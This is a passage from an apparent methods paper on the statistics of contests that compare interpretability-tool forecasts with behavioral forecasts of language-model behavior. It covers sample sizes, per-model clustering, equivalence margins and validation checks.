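ln(r/(1 − r)) = a + b · ln(q_B/(1 − q_B)) + c · ln(q_I/(1 − q_I)).

Organizers choose a, b and c to give the best log score on the studied models and shifts, freeze them, and apply the formula to the held-out cases. In the example, a = 0 and b = c ≈ 1.3 recover the true probabilities exactly and give a log score of 0.17. Organizers should compare the formula's score with that of the same formula fitted without its last term. Otherwise, part of the gain might come from correcting the behavioral side's calibration, which requires no knowledge of the activations.

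This test also avoids a weakness of the uplift design, which relies on one forecaster to weigh the transcript and the tool's output. AuditBench's investigator often misused good evidence from a tool, whereas a fitted formula would give weight to a useful signal. On CHIVE, adding the natural-language autoencoder's clues to the transcript forecasts barely changed the AUROC, so poor use of those clues is unlikely to explain the tool's failure there.

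### How many questions

Before opening the test, organizers should work out how many questions they need to detect the smallest difference they care about. Let Δ be that difference and s the standard deviation of the paired difference on one question. For a two-sided test at the 5% level that has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of Δ, the number of independent questions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · s²/Δ².

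The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, called the power of the test. With s = 0.2 and Δ = 0.02, the formula gives (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.2²/0.02² = 784.

| Difference in Brier score | s = 0.1 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 784 | 3,136 | 7,056 |
| 0.02 | 196 | 784 | 1,764 |
| 0.03 | 88 | 349 | 784 |
| 0.05 | 32 | 126 | 283 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions. Testing nine combinations of tool and forecaster also raises the number needed, from 784 to about 1,300 under the strictest threshold in Holm's procedure.

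The invented registration for the lease assistant had 40 messages and a margin of 0.03. If s is 0.2, the standard error is 0.032, larger than the margin, and the 95% interval extends about 0.06 either way. Such a contest would probably be undecided no matter how good the tool was. The *evalci* library calculates how many questions are needed to detect a gap in accuracy, and can simulate cases where the same questions are hard for both models. Its documentation cites earlier research that found standard-sized test sets in language processing are too small to detect many of the differences that papers report.

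Contests about rare acts need far more questions, because the number of times the act happens matters more than the number of times it could have. Serafini and colleagues compare two earthquake forecasts over 10,000 map cells, one giving each cell a 0.1% chance of an earthquake and the other a third of that. Both the Brier and log scores favor the higher forecast only if more than 12 cells have an earthquake, and the lower one only if fewer than 2 do. If the higher forecast is exactly right, about 10 cells should have an earthquake, and the chance of more than 12 is only about 21%. A contest about an act that a model commits once in 1,000 runs would face the same difficulty. Organizers could look for situations in which the act is more common, or accept that the contest can detect only very large differences in skill.

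### Many questions about few models

The 784 questions have to be independent, and questions about the same model usually aren't. If the interpretability side has misread a model's goal, it will probably lose on most questions about that model. Let m be the number of questions per model, and ρ the correlation between the paired differences on two questions about the same model. Organizers then have to multiply the number of questions by

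1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 20 questions per model and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 4.8, so the contest needs about 3,760 questions, which means testing 189 models. The table shows the results for other numbers of questions per model.

| Questions per model | Models needed | Total questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 784 |
| 5 | 283 | 1,415 |
| 20 | 189 | 3,780 |
| 100 | 164 | 16,400 |

At this correlation, organizers need at least 157 models, no matter how many questions they ask. Going from 20 questions per model to 100 reduces the number of models needed by only 25. Organizers who can fine-tune small models cheaply should train more of them and ask each a few questions, while those working with expensive models should ask each about 20 and accept a less precise result.

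Few existing collections are this large. Pando has 720 models and Li and colleagues trained 270 parentheses networks, but AuditBench has 56. With 20 questions on each of 56 models, a contest could detect a difference as small as about 0.037. With eight held-out models, the smallest detectable difference would be about 0.10, and unlimited questions would reduce it only to about 0.09. A lead that large would be obvious from the scores. The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, so organizers should estimate it in a pilot. Models that share a recipe are also related, which raises the requirement.

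Miller found that on DROP, a reading test for language models with many questions on each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. DROP's 9,622 questions therefore carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correct standard error was only 10% larger than the one calculated assuming independence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

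Cases from the same model are related, so organizers should treat the model as the unit of analysis. They can average the paired differences for each model and calculate the standard error from those averages, or run a bootstrap that draws whole models. With only eight models, either method tends to give intervals that are too narrow. If every model answers the same 30 problems, as in the AIMO challenge, cases are also related through the problems, and the bootstrap should draw both models and problems.

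### Telling a tie from a contest that is too small

Serafini and colleagues point out that a confidence interval that includes zero can mean either that the two sides' forecasts perform alike or that there are too few data, though they treat it as a valid verdict of no preference. To tell these apart, organizers need an equivalence margin, the largest difference they consider too small to matter. They declare a tie only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. The usual procedure uses a 90% interval, which amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin.

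The table applies a margin of 0.02 to four invented results. A positive lead favors the interpretability side.

| Average lead | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.030 | 0.008 | 0.014 to 0.046 | 0.017 to 0.043 | Interpretability side is better |
| 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.020 | 0.005 to 0.019 | Better, but by too little to matter |
| 0.004 | 0.007 | −0.010 to 0.018 | −0.008 to 0.016 | Tie |
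| 0.004 | 0.030 | −0.055 to 0.063 | −0.045 to 0.053 | Undecided |

The last two contests have the same average lead but support different conclusions. When Karvonen and colleagues varied the tool budgets with Opus as the forecaster, every interval for the change in AUROC included zero. That result amounts to a tie only if the intervals were narrow enough to rule out any gain large enough to matter.

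The margin should depend on how people will use the forecasts. Under the formula for the expected Brier penalty, a forecaster who is off by 10 percentage points on every question scores 0.01 worse on average than one who knows the true probabilities, and one who is off by 14 points scores 0.02 worse. If an error of 14 points would never change a decision about releasing the model, 0.02 is a reasonable margin. Organizers can also compare the margin with how much the evidence they already have improves the score. If reading transcripts improves it from 0.25 to 0.18, a margin of 0.02 means ignoring any tool that adds less than about a third of that improvement. A developer with a cheap tool and thousands of models to check might want a smaller margin.

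Organizers should not set the margin for a tie at the smallest difference their contest can detect. With eight models, that margin would be about 0.10, and organizers would declare a tie between forecasters whose difference matters a great deal. They also have to fix the margin before seeing any results, as *A Calibrated Instrument* does with its equivalence bounds, because they could otherwise widen it until almost any result counted as a tie.

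Confirming a tie takes slightly more data than finding a winner. If the two sides are in fact equally good, an 80% chance of a 90% interval inside ±0.02 requires

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² · s²/0.02² ≈ 857

independent questions when s = 0.2. With 20 questions per model and the same correlation as before, that is about 4,110 questions, or 206 models.

Contest organizers should test their analysis before running it on the real forecasts. *A Calibrated Instrument* compares two samples from the same model, where no true difference exists, and checks that its statistics find none. Organizers can similarly enter the same behavioral forecaster twice, with fresh sampling each time, and repeat the analysis on many sets of practice questions. If it finds a significant difference in much more than 5% of them, the standard errors are too small, most likely because they were calculated as if related questions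 were independent. Organizers should also enter a forecaster with a known advantage, such as one that has seen five of each model's 30 answers. An analysis that can't detect that advantage has little chance of detecting a smaller one from an interpretability tool.
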